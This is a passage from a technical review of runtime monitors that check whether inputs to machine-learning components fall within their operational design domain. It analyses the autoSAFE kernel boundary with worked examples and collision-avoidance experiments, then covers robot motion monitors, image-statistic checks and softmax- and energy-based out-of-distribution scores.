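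The tool therefore divides the parameter space into cells that match the resolution of the sensors. From each occupied cell it keeps the one record closest to the mean of the cell's records, breaking ties by a fixed sorting order. It documents the number of merged records and their sources, but these do not affect the kernels. This deliberately differs from density estimation, so an operating condition that the system visited 600 times supports its surroundings no more than one it visited once.

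When records have several parameters, the distance between two of them mixes units such as feet and seconds. A difference of 100 feet would outweigh a difference of ten seconds because the number is larger. Scaling each parameter by fixed bounds, for instance to the range from −1 to 1, removes this problem. If the bounds are converted along with the data, the boundary is the same whether altitude is recorded in feet or metres.

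For some parameters, the numerical difference between two values does not measure how different they really are. In the horizontal collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues study, the bearing to the other aircraft is an angle. Bearings of 179° and −179° differ by 2°, but the kernels compute a difference of 358°. The previous advisory is a category coded from 0 to 4, but the kernels place advisory 4 four times as far from advisory 0 as advisory 1 is. These problems are easy to overlook, so engineers should check for them in each parameter. A parameter that never varies in the data, such as the intruder's vertical speed in VerticalCAS, has to be left out of the kernels. The monitor then needs a separate check that the parameter still has its usual value.

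### Kernels on every anchor

For each anchor i, a Gaussian kernel gives the local affinity

α_i(x) = exp(−½ · Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / v_ik)

where k runs over the parameters and v_ik is the variance of the kernel along parameter k. The overall affinity combines the local ones:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

Π stands for the product over all anchors. This is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, known as a noisy-OR. Two local affinities of 0.5 give 0.75, and three give 0.875. The score cannot exceed 1, as a plain sum could. Unlike the average in a density estimate, it never falls when an anchor is added and the widths stay the same. Every anchor has an affinity of exactly 1, however rare the condition was in the log.

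A full covariance matrix could set the widths of the kernel at each anchor, but N anchors with n parameters would require up to N·n² numbers. Christensen and colleagues use only the diagonal entries, so a kernel can stretch along individual parameter axes but cannot tilt. These kernels fit poorly when the domain is a narrow diagonal band, such as speeds that rise with altitude, unless the anchors are dense.

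The remaining variances follow from one rule:

v_i = (κ − λ) · exp(−η · d_i) + λ

Here d_i is the distance from anchor i to its nearest neighbour, κ is the upper limit for the variance and λ the lower limit, and η determines how quickly the variance falls as an anchor becomes more isolated. Engineers can use one distance for all parameters or a separate distance for each. The constants come from the data:

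- η = γ / d̃
- κ = (s · d̃)², with s = √(ln N)
- λ = λ_rel · κ

Here d̃ is the median of all nearest-neighbour distances. This leaves two numbers to choose by hand, γ and λ_rel. The standard settings in the experiments are γ = 1 and λ_rel = e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The lower limit keeps the variance of a very isolated anchor from becoming so small that dividing by it causes numerical errors.

Apart from this limit, the width of a kernel is s · d̃ · exp(−γ · d_i / (2d̃)). An anchor whose nearest neighbour is at the median distance has a width of 0.61 · s · d̃. At three times the median distance, the factor falls to 0.22. Isolated anchors thus get narrow kernels, whereas adaptive density estimators usually widen the kernels where data are sparse, to bridge the gaps. The narrowing is a precaution, since a lone record may be an outlier or a logging error, while a cluster of records probably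 belongs to the domain.

### The five speeds, calculated

For the shuttle, assume de-duplication has left the five speeds as anchors. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, so their median d̃ is 1. With γ = 1, η is also 1. Since N = 5, s is √(ln 5) = 1.27 and κ is 1.609. The lower limit λ is 0.000073.

| Anchor | Distance to nearest neighbour | Variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 and 13 km/h | 1 | 0.592 | 0.77 |
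| 20 km/h | 7 | 0.00154 | 0.039 |

At 11.5 km/h, the anchors at 11 and 12 each contribute a local affinity of 0.810, and those at 10 and 13 each contribute 0.150. The anchor at 20 contributes almost nothing. The overall affinity is 1 − 0.190² × 0.850² = 0.974. The one-class SVM rejected this speed with the same kernel width.

At 15 km/h, the nearest anchor, at 13, contributes 0.034 and the anchor at 12 adds 0.0005, for a total affinity of 0.035. At 20.1 km/h, the lone record is only 0.1 km/h away, but the affinity is just 0.039 because its kernel is so narrow that this distance is more than two and a half kernel widths. A kernel as wide as the other four would have given 0.99.

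With a threshold of 0.5, the domain consists of the speeds from about 9.06 to 13.94 km/h and a narrow band from 19.95 to 20.05 km/h. The convex hull would accept everything from 10 to 20 km/h. The narrow band is of little practical use, since a shuttle cannot hold its speed that precisely, and it shows a drawback of the cautious width rule. If the shuttle is meant to drive at 20 km/h, engineers have to record more speeds around that value. The rule cannot distinguish a permitted but rare condition from an error in the log.

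### Shrinking kernels around known outside points

Engineers sometimes know of conditions that the domain must exclude, such as aircraft encounters with little vertical separation and only a few seconds left. Christensen and colleagues call these "out-of-distribution samples", although they matter because they lie outside the specified domain. A Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere, so the affinity at such a point cannot be zero. The method instead requires it to be at most ξ, which engineers can lower for systems whose failure would have worse consequences.

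The tool enforces the limit with a loop. It finds the outside point with the highest affinity and stops if that affinity is at most ξ. Otherwise, it finds the kernel that contributes most at that point, multiplies its variances by a factor c between 0 and 1, and repeats the search. The anchors do not move.

Suppose the shuttle must not drive at 14 km/h, and let ξ = 0.01 and c = 0.5. Halving the variance of a Gaussian kernel squares its value at every point.

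| Step | Kernel shrunk | Contribution of 13 | Contribution of 12 | Affinity at 14 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.430 | 0.034 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

After two steps, the kernels at 12 and 13 contribute exactly the same amount. In the table, the kernel at 12 shrinks first, but shrinking the one at 13 first gives the same kernels after step 4. By then the variance is an eighth of its original value at 13 and half at 12.

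The exclusion also lowers the affinity of permitted speeds, because a kernel shrinks in all directions, including away from the outside point. At 12.5 km/h, between two recorded speeds, the affinity falls from 0.97 to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the shuttle may still drive at 12.5 km/h, and the upper edge of the domain moves from 13.94 to about 13.3 km/h. With a threshold of 0.8, the domain has a gap from about 12.4 to 12.7 km/h, and the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the shuttle accelerated through it. Engineers who add outside points should therefore recheck the affinity of permitted conditions. The limit ξ holds only at the listed points, so it gives no guarantee for dangerous conditions that nobody has listed.

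### Why the shrinking always ends

It isn't obvious that the loop stops, because reducing one violation leaves others, and several kernels can each contribute a little. Christensen and colleagues prove that it does by working out how small each contribution has to be. Define

ξ_N = 1 − (1 − ξ)^(1/N)

If all N local affinities at a point are at most ξ_N, the product of the terms 1 − α_i is at least 1 − ξ, so the overall affinity is at most ξ. Therefore, if a point still violates the limit, at least one kernel contributes more than ξ_N at that point. The loop picks the largest contributor, so it only shrinks kernels that exceed ξ_N at that point.

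The loop shrinks each kernel only finitely many times. No anchor coincides with an outside point, and there are finitely many outside points, so each anchor has a positive minimum distance to them. Each shrinking step multiplies the kernel's exponent at these points by 1/c. After a number of steps that we can calculate in advance, the kernel contributes at most ξ_N at every outside point, and the loop never selects it again. The total number of steps is at most the sum of these numbers over all anchors.

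For the shuttle, ξ_N is 1 − 0.99^(1/5) = 0.0020. At 14 km/h, the kernel at 13 needs three halvings to fall below this value, and the kernel at 12 needs one. The other three are below it from the start. The bound is therefore four steps, which is the number the loop takes.

The proof requires that no record be both an anchor and an outside point. If the log contains 13 km/h as acceptable and an engineer also lists 13 km/h as forbidden, the affinity there is 1 however small the variance is. Such a contradiction usually means that a parameter is missing, such as road surface if 13 km/h is safe on a dry road but not on ice. An outside point extremely close to an anchor causes a milder form of the problem, because the kernel has to become almost as narrow as a single point.

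### The membership test

A condition x is inside the domain if

α(x) ≥ ζ

where ζ is the membership threshold. Engineers can set it from the records that the tool held back, so that only a chosen share of permitted conditions falls below it. The tool then checks that ζ is larger than ξ, since otherwise a known outside point could pass the test.

Every threshold ζ uses the same affinity function, so the domains are nested, and a stricter ζ can only remove conditions. Thomas and colleagues point out that the one-class SVM lacks this property when engineers change ν, because each value of ν requires a new optimisation. Nesting lets engineers add a warning that comes before the alarm. For example, before anyone excluded 14 km/h, a warning threshold of 0.8 and an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have triggered the warning at about 13.6 km/h and the alarm at about 13.9 km/h as the shuttle accelerated.

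With many anchors, ordinary computer arithmetic cannot evaluate the formula accurately. Suppose 20 anchors each contribute a local affinity of 0.9. The product of the terms 1 − α_i is then 10^(−20), and the affinity is 1 − 10^(−20). Standard double-precision numbers just below 1 are spaced about 10^(−16) apart, so the computer rounds the affinity to exactly 1. A condition with 40 such anchors gets the same value, although it has far more support. In the vertical collision-avoidance data, with 622,110 anchors, Christensen and colleagues found that direct evaluation returned exactly 1 for 26.3% of the conditions they tried, so no threshold could separate those conditions from one another.

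The solution is to add logarithms instead of multiplying:

S(x) = ln(1 − α(x)) = Σ ln(1 − α_i(x))

The two conditions now have values of about −46 and −92, which are easy to distinguish. The test α(x) ≥ ζ becomes S(x) ≤ ln(1 − ζ), which gives the same result in exact arithmetic. For the shuttle at 11.5 km/h, S is −3.64. A threshold of ζ = 0.5 corresponds to ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the monitor accepts the speed.

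Each test evaluates all N kernels in all n parameters. With 622,110 anchors and four parameters, each query requires about 2.5 million squared differences. A one-class SVM with a small ν needs much less computation because it uses only the support vectors.

### How the boundary changes with more data

In the first version of the paper, users chose κ and η themselves. That works for a particular data set but goes wrong as data accumulate. Every kernel has a faint tail beyond the edge of the domain, and the noisy-OR adds these tails together. With enough anchors, the combined tails exceed the threshold well outside the domain. For fixed constants, Christensen and colleagues prove that the accepted region stays within a distance of

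ρ = √(2κ · ln(N/ζ))

from the true one. This upper bound grows with N. For κ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, it is 2.4 with ten anchors and 4.5 with 10,000. A bound that grows does not prove that the region itself grows, but their simulations show that it does.

The current rule avoids this by tying the widths to the median distance d̃, which shrinks as the anchors become denser. The factor s = √(ln N) slowly widens the kernels relative to the spacing as N grows, from 1.27 median distances at N = 5 to 2.63 at N = 1,000 and 3.65 at N = 622,110. (These figures are for κ, the largest possible variance.) Some growth is necessary because random points always leave some gaps several times larger than the typical distance. If the widths were a constant multiple of d̃, more data would only reproduce the same pattern of gaps on a smaller scale.

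The convergence theorem for this rule assumes that there are at least two parameters and that the anchors are drawn independently and uniformly from a bounded region with a reasonably regular boundary. For any threshold ζ strictly between 0 and 1, with probability one, the rule eventually accepts almost every point inside the region as N grows and eventually rejects every fixed point at some distance outside it. The volume where the estimated and true regions disagree goes to zero.

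In the proof, the median distance d̃ shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n). A point inside the region has an anchor so close that this anchor's kernel alone, which is wider than d̃ by the factor √(ln N), gives an affinity near 1. For a point at distance δ outside the region, each of the N kernels contributes at most exp(−δ²/(2κ)), so their sum is at most N times that value. Because κ shrinks almost as fast as N^(−2/n), the exponential falls much faster than N grows.

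The theorem requires at least two parameters because of the width rule. The anchor closest to a point may itself be isolated and have a narrow kernel. With two or more parameters, this narrowing grows more slowly than any power of ln N, and the factor s compensates for it. With one parameter, it can grow like a power of ln N, possibly too fast for s to compensate, so the theorem does not cover the shuttle example. The theorem also applies only to the region before any shrinking around outside points, and it does not specify how many anchors are enough.

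Uniform and independent sampling is the assumption least likely to hold for operational data, because consecutive log entries resemble each other and most systems spend most of their time in routine conditions. Cuevas and Fraiman's theorem for kernel density estimates does not require uniform sampling, but the user must choose a suitable threshold.

Uneven sampling directly affects autoSAFE's kernels. With N = 1,000 and γ = 1, two anchors that are one median distance apart and are each other's nearest neighbours each contribute a local affinity of 0.95 at the midpoint between them. In a rarely visited part of the domain, where the anchors are three median distances apart, each contributes 0.04. Unless other nearby anchors contribute enough affinity, the monitor would raise an alarm there at most thresholds, even if the system works well under those conditions.

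## How well the kernel boundary works

Christensen and colleagues tested autoSAFE on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, and on records from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The records cover the artificial domains evenly but leave most of the aircraft systems' domains empty, and the results for the aircraft systems are much worse.

### Artificial domains

Four of the domains are two-dimensional shapes inside a square: the part of the square on one side of a slanted line, a ring, the two separate discs from the convex-hull example, and a curved band that the team calls a banana. The fifth is a five-dimensional cube with some of its corners cut off. For each domain, the team drew 1,000 anchors at random from inside it and 100,000 test points from a box twice as wide, then scored the test points with autoSAFE and six standard methods.

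The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where "positive" means inside the domain. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and the area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while random scores give an area equal to the share of test points inside the domain, which is only 3.5% for the two discs.

| Method | Slanted line | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
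|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| One-class SVM | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |

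(A Gaussian mixture describes the records as a few bell-shaped clusters. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the five closest records, and Isolation Forest scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest.)

In two dimensions, autoSAFE never comes first, but it stays within 0.016 of the best method and clearly beats the convex hull on every shape with a gap or a bend. Its results differ from those of the nearest-neighbour score by at most 0.002 in every column. So for ranking conditions, the kernels add very little to a plain distance, which also doesn't depend on the order of the records. Any reason to prefer autoSAFE must come from its other features, mainly the fixed range of the score and the way it enforces known outside points.

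The one-class SVM's 0.337 on the banana probably reflects a badly chosen kernel width. The team selected the width using the average margin on the training records, though Thomas and colleagues had warned that the method is sensitive to this choice. The comparison also uses only one random seed, so differences in the third decimal place mean little.

A good ranking does not guarantee a good boundary. With hand-set kernel constants, autoSAFE reached areas of 0.966 to 0.995 on the slanted-line domain, but at ζ = 0.5 the accepted region overlapped the true one by only 0.19 to 0.29 (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). The current rule for the widths raises this overlap to between 0.86 and 0.90.

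At the same threshold, autoSAFE's overlap is 0.86 on the two discs and 0.78 on the banana, compared with 0.49 and 0.34 for the convex hull. On the ring, the hull scores slightly higher, 0.898 to 0.892, because the hole it wrongly accepts is smaller than the total area of the thin band autoSAFE wrongly accepts along the edges. autoSAFE's wrongly accepted points lie 0.14 from the true boundary on average, compared with 0.36 for the hull. Which error is worse depends on the conditions inside the hole.

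### Tails that add up

In five dimensions, autoSAFE ranks third, behind the Gaussian mixture and the one-class SVM. The bigger problem is that, with its boundary at ζ = 0.5, it accepted 86% of the test points outside the domain. Only about 2% of the test points lie inside the domain, so the accepted region was roughly 40 times as large as the domain.

The cause is the noisy-OR formula, which adds up small contributions from many anchors. If each of 1,000 anchors contributes a local affinity of 0.0007, the overall affinity is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.50. A Gaussian kernel falls to 0.0007 at 3.8 widths from its anchor.

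This hardly matters in two dimensions because the kernels are small. With 1,000 anchors, the widest kernels on the slanted-line domain are about 7% as wide as the distance from the centre of the square to its side. In five dimensions, the same number of anchors is sparse. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour is roughly a third of the distance from the centre to the side, and the rule multiplies it by 2.63. This makes the widest kernels nearly as wide as the domain's half-width, so most anchors contribute a little almost everywhere in the test box.

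Narrower kernels reduce the problem. When Christensen and colleagues divided the widths by the square root of the number of parameters, the overlap in five dimensions rose from below 0.03 to between 0.22 and 0.29. Setting the multiple to 0.75 instead of 2.63 raised it to 0.65. But kernels that are too narrow leave holes when there are few records. On the ring with 100 anchors, the square-root correction lowered the overlap from 0.77 to 0.68. They leave finding the right correction to future work.

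The other remedy is a higher threshold, set from the held-out records. The team tested this on the slanted-line, ring and five-dimensional domains with false-exclusion budgets (the highest acceptable share of permitted conditions rejected) of 1%, 5% and 10%. The observed shares were close to the budgets (0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4%), and the monitor still rejected 94–99.8% of outside points. The 86% result is therefore mainly a reason not to use a round number such as 0.5 as the threshold.

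### Collision avoidance

The two aircraft systems are VerticalCAS (VCAS) and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. The VCAS domain covers altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet either way, vertical speeds of up to 3,000 feet per minute either way, the last 40 seconds before the closest approach, and nine possible previous advisories. HCAS has seven parameters. Both specified domains are boxes, so a range check would reproduce them exactly. The test measures how much of each box autoSAFE can recover from recorded states.

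The team used a million test points for each system. They drew half of them evenly from slightly enlarged parameter ranges and made the other half by shifting randomly chosen anchors a small distance.

| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the domain | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision at every threshold | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
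| Threshold for a 10% false-exclusion budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

High precision is easy to achieve on this test. Accepting every test point would give a precision of 0.789 and 0.738. The outside points all lie just beyond the permitted ranges, where there are few records, so almost any boundary that stays close to the records would do well.

At the calibrated threshold, the monitor rejected 41% of the permitted VCAS points and 54% of the permitted HCAS points, despite a budget of 10%. The budget applies to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones, not to permitted conditions that the records leave out.

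Even these recall figures overstate the method's performance. At the lowest threshold, the VCAS monitor accepted 0.633 × 0.789 ≈ 0.50 of all test points, and exactly half of the test points were shifted anchors. Most plausibly, the monitor accepted nearly all of the shifted anchors and almost none of the evenly spread points, so recall on the evenly spread points alone would be close to zero. For HCAS, the same calculation gives an accepted fraction of 0.48.

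The distribution of the records explains this. Stefani and colleagues found records in only 3.4% of their 192,000 combinations of VerticalCAS states, using simulations from the same research group. A later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), shows where the gaps are. The simulations staged near-collisions, so most altitude differences are within 500 feet, although that paper's domain extends to 2,800 feet. The aircraft's vertical speeds fall into only 64% of the 100 bins, probably because the aircraft mostly flew the few climb and descent rates that the advisories command.

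Most of the empty space appears only when the parameters are combined, as they are in the kernels' measurements. Taken individually, the altitude differences fill 90% of their bins and the times to closest approach fill all of theirs.

Christensen and colleagues attribute the low recall to the records rather than the reconstruction. That is fair if the monitor is meant to mark where test data exist. But these rejections are false alarms when judged against the specified domain, and a collision-avoidance system that switches itself off in an unusual encounter is of little use to the pilot. The low recall is a reason to record or simulate many more conditions before building a boundary this way.

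With such records, the estimated domain also depends heavily on the method used to draw its boundary. The team fitted seven other regions to the same anchors and compared each with autoSAFE's region at the lowest threshold. For VCAS, the overlap ranged from 0.25 with a kernel density estimate to 0.79 with the dense cores that a clustering algorithm found. None of these regions is the ground truth, so the figures do not show which method is right.

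### A forbidden region

In another VCAS experiment, the team excluded from the domain altitude differences of at most 300 feet with at most eight seconds left. This region contains 62,192 of the 622,110 records. The team built the boundary from 20,000 of the remaining records and measured how often each method wrongly accepted held-out points from the excluded region.

The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them, because it fills the space between the permitted records on either side. Without any information about the region, autoSAFE accepted 4.2%. When the team supplied all 62,192 forbidden records as outside points, with an affinity limit of 0.01, the share of wrongly accepted points fell to 0.55%. This took 4,389 shrinking steps on 235 kernels.

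This shows that the shrinking works on real records, but the test had tens of thousands of examples of what must not happen, and few projects have that many. Engineers could also describe this forbidden region precisely enough to exclude it completely with two inequalities. Outside points are more useful for dangerous conditions that engineers have observed but cannot put into a formula.

The shrinking also makes the monitor reject some permitted conditions, as in the shuttle example. The team measured this on the slanted-line and ring domains in 72 configurations, with 10 to 1,000 outside points and different limits and step sizes. The loop always finished, after at most 32,551 steps. In the worst case, the shrinking made the monitor reject 5% of the permitted test points it had previously accepted.

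### Parameters that the kernels misread

Because autoSAFE's kernels cannot tilt, they fit a narrow diagonal band poorly. Christensen and colleagues compared tilted and untilted kernels on narrow bands, using 100 anchors. On a level band, the two did about equally well. Tilting raised the overlap from 0.19 to 0.26 on a band at 45 degrees, and from 0.17 to 0.24 on a steeper band.

More records help even without tilting. With 1,000 anchors, the standard version reached an overlap of 0.92 on the level band, 0.81 on the diagonal one and 0.74 on the steepest. The convergence theorem also holds for correlated parameters, but they require more data, which is a real drawback for a system with many related parameters.

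In HCAS, the test points and the specified domain account for angles wrapping around at 180°, but the kernels do not. This may explain part of HCAS's lower recall, but the team did not measure the effect. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump. The team defends treating VCAS advisory codes as plain numbers on the grounds that neighbouring codes stand for similar commands. With categorical inputs, engineers could instead build a separate boundary for each category, but each would have fewer records.

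The team also measured the effect of duplicate records. On the ring, duplicating 10% of the anchors once reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free region to 0.97. With more duplicates the overlap fell to 0.69, and merging records within the same resolution cell raised it back to 0.94. Merging depends on knowing the sensors' true resolution, because cells that are too large combine different conditions and cells that are too small leave duplicates in place.

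### The cost of a query

Checking 10,000 queries against all 600,000 anchors of a five-dimensional domain took 3.17 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds each, on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. That is fast enough for most control loops, but the computer processed the queries as a batch, and aircraft do not carry this hardware. The team notes that the full version of the new collision-avoidance system needs too much memory for current avionics, which is why researchers compress it into neural networks. A monitor that stores hundreds of thousands of anchors could have the same problem.

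One shortcut is to evaluate only the nearest anchors. With the nearest 512, the same queries took 1.52 seconds and 3.2% of the decisions at ζ = 0.5 changed. With the nearest 128, they took 0.63 seconds and 7.1% changed. Leaving out kernels can only lower the affinity, so at a fixed threshold the shortcut may reject inputs that the full calculation accepts, but never the reverse. Below about 230,000 anchors, searching for the nearest 512 takes longer than evaluating every anchor.

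The boundary can also be built from fewer records. On artificial domains, boundaries from different random sets of 3,000 anchors overlapped by about 0.96 on average, compared with less than 0.8 for sets of 100. For VCAS, recall with 5,000 anchors was within 0.001 of recall with all 622,110. The VCAS result is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the test points are again shifted anchors, which a boundary built from any set of anchors will mostly accept.

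### Recorded does not mean safe

An operating log records which conditions occurred, but not whether the system handled them well. In the full VCAS boundary, all 62,192 states with little separation and only seconds left are anchors, so each has an affinity of exactly 1. Including them may well be correct, since a collision-avoidance system has to work in those states. But the state variables alone aren't enough to tell, so someone has to check whether the advice was right and whether the aircraft missed each other.

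Dense records make this worse. Suppose the shuttle's operators regularly drive slightly too fast past a school, and this has not yet led to an accident. Their log then contains many similar but distinct records of the speeding. Because autoSAFE gives closely spaced anchors wide kernels, the speeding becomes one of the best-supported parts of the domain.

Engineers can filter the log by outcome before they build the boundary, much as Torfah and colleagues labelled each window of a taxiing run by what happened next. Filtering removes known failures but leaves in cases that succeeded by luck. Christensen and colleagues accept this limit, describing the boundary as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and treating the safety of the system inside it as a separate question.

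The description of the software is less careful. The *autoSAFE* page on PyPI, the public index for Python packages, describes the tool as producing "semantically correct" domains from data alone and as a way to ensure safe operation. Its example code uses a threshold of 0.8, which is not a good value to copy. The calibrated threshold for VCAS was above 0.99, and the useful thresholds in the five-dimensional test were also very close to 1.

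### What nobody has tested yet

In all of these experiments, the test points come from the same sources as the anchors or from simple geometric shapes. Christensen and colleagues did not test how the boundary performs when operation differs from development, for instance after a sensor replacement that shifts every altitude reading by 50 feet, or when labels are wrong. A single wrong label should do limited damage because isolated records have narrow kernels. A systematic labelling error would produce a cluster of wrong records with wide kernels, and the width rule would not limit the damage.

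The tests also did not run the monitor in a closed loop, where an alarm changes what the system does next. They classified isolated points, so they did not measure detection delay or the number of alarms per flight hour, or show whether an alarm leaves enough time to react.

The team claims as one advantage that the affinity falls smoothly and can trigger a warning before the system leaves its domain. In the VCAS test, raising the threshold from almost zero to 0.9923 lowered recall only from 0.633 to 0.592. This means only about 4% of the permitted test points scored between those thresholds, and nearly all the others were clearly in or clearly out. With so many anchors, the warning zone may be too thin to give much notice. In the HCAS test, 19% of the permitted points scored in between.

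No independent group seems to have replicated or criticised the results in print. The code is public, so replication would mainly require suitable records.

### Kernel monitors that check motion

*Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Marco, Morley and Tomlin, 2023) describes an earlier kernel monitor that ran on a real four-legged robot as it walked in circles three metres across. The monitor checks whether the robot is moving as expected, rather than whether its current state resembles a recorded one.

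The expectation comes from a Gaussian process, a kernel method that predicts a value and its uncertainty. Marco and colleagues trained it on ten minutes of walking on flat ground. It uses the robot's position, heading and commanded speeds to generate 20 possible paths for the next three seconds. The monitor compares these paths with the one the robot actually took. The team scaled the errors to between 0 and 1 and counted every time step with an error above 0.5 as out of distribution.

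| Situation | Kernel built from the robot's data | Standard kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope pulling on the body | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocky ground | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Pokes with a pole | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The standard kernel was useless here because it raised an alarm during most of the normal walk. The kernel built from the robot's own data separated the situations well. The rope and the rocks affected only part of each circle, and a perfect monitor would have raised no alarm during the rest, so the percentages for the disturbances are not detection rates.

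The true false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1.8%. That figure comes from the walking data the team used for training, and they scaled the errors after the experiment, using the results from all four situations. A live monitor would have to fix its scale in advance. The monitor also needs up to three seconds of movement to complete a comparison. The alarm had no effect on the robot, which followed the same controller throughout, and the team left connecting the alarm to the controller for future work.

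The motion monitor can detect rocky ground that autoSAFE cannot. The robot's recorded parameters do not include ground type, so a robot on rocks can have a position, heading and speed that fall inside a boundary around recorded states. The monitor detects the rocks because the robot no longer moves as predicted, but by then the robot is already walking on them.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies kernels to a robot's planned actions. The robot's control policy repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, so consecutive plans overlap in time. In familiar situations, they should largely agree where they overlap. At each step, a monitor samples several plans and uses a Gaussian kernel to measure how much they differ from the previous step's samples over that overlap. It treats a large difference as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. This method needs no stored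 map of operating conditions, but it would miss a policy that keeps making the same wrong plan.

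## Detecting unfamiliar images, text and other complex inputs

The kernel boundary had at most seven parameters. A colour image of 1280 × 960 pixels contains about 3.7 million numbers, and a boundary that treated each one as a parameter would be useless. A range check on single pixels accepts random noise, because nearly every pixel is dark in some training images and bright in others. Measuring the distance between whole images works little better. Shifting a camera by one pixel changes most of the numbers in a picture of gravel without changing anything that matters, while a person far below a drone may change only a few hundred.

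Text has a similar problem. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words identified by arbitrary numbers, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like token 9,000. Deleting the word "not" removes only one token but can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

A written operational design domain (ODD) can't be checked directly against an image, because nobody can write down which pixel values count as "fog". Dario and colleagues point out that limits set for the whole system do not always match boundaries in the model's input data. Monitors for complex inputs therefore reduce the input to something smaller, such as a few image statistics, the model's output or its internal activations, and compare that with the same quantity for the training data. Most measure how closely an input resembles the training data, which is only indirect evidence of whether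 it falls within the ODD.

### A few numbers per image

The cheapest monitors compute simple statistics before the model runs. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, use four of them to protect DLR's detector of people on a landing site. Each lies between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the mean grey value divided by 255.
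- Saturation is the mean colour saturation divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy is −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. Low contrast lowers it.
- The edge value is the share of pixels that reach at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness.

Engineers can choose fixed limits or derive them from the training images. To derive them, Torens and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each statistic. They then place the limit at a quantile beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. If the limits for each of the four statistics exclude 1% of the training images, the monitor rejects up to 4% of them.

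The team recorded 6,993 images on twelve drone flights. Before the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed close to their usual values, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any limit between those values would have separated all the taped images from the rest. However, the test covered only one kind of blur over one airfield, and clear images of fresh snow might also have few edges.

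A statistic only reveals faults that affect it, so the choice of statistics matters. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a process for choosing them and reports that a monitor with the selected properties can filter out images that violate the ODD or lie outside the model scope.

Physical limits remain useful alongside image statistics. On 587 labelled images from the drone flights, the detector found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images within the limits for height, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. Leaving the landing cone was a very weak sign of failure for the runway detector, but the drone flights went much further outside their limits, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

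None of these checks is designed to react to new content. A dog on the landing site barely changes the brightness of the image.

### Scores from the model's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l_i into positive values that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j)

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when this score is too low. The score requires almost no extra computation, and researchers still include it in most comparisons.

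Softmax always divides the whole probability among the known classes, so a classifier can assign a high probability to one of them even when the input belongs to none. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a probability above 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

The ODIN method divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax, which makes extreme probabilities less common. In the clothing experiment, T = 3 with a threshold of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing while preserving performance on the digits. ODIN also changes the input slightly to raise the top score, because the score tends to rise more for familiar inputs. This step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network.

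The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_i e^(l_i)

The detector flags inputs with high energy. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the softmax values unchanged, so the energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

### Distances between features

The layer before the logits outputs a feature vector z that represents the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, z has 2,048 entries. Training moves images of the same class closer together in this space, so the distance between two images' feature vectors reflects differences in their content better than the distance between their pixels does.

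Lee, Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class in 2018:

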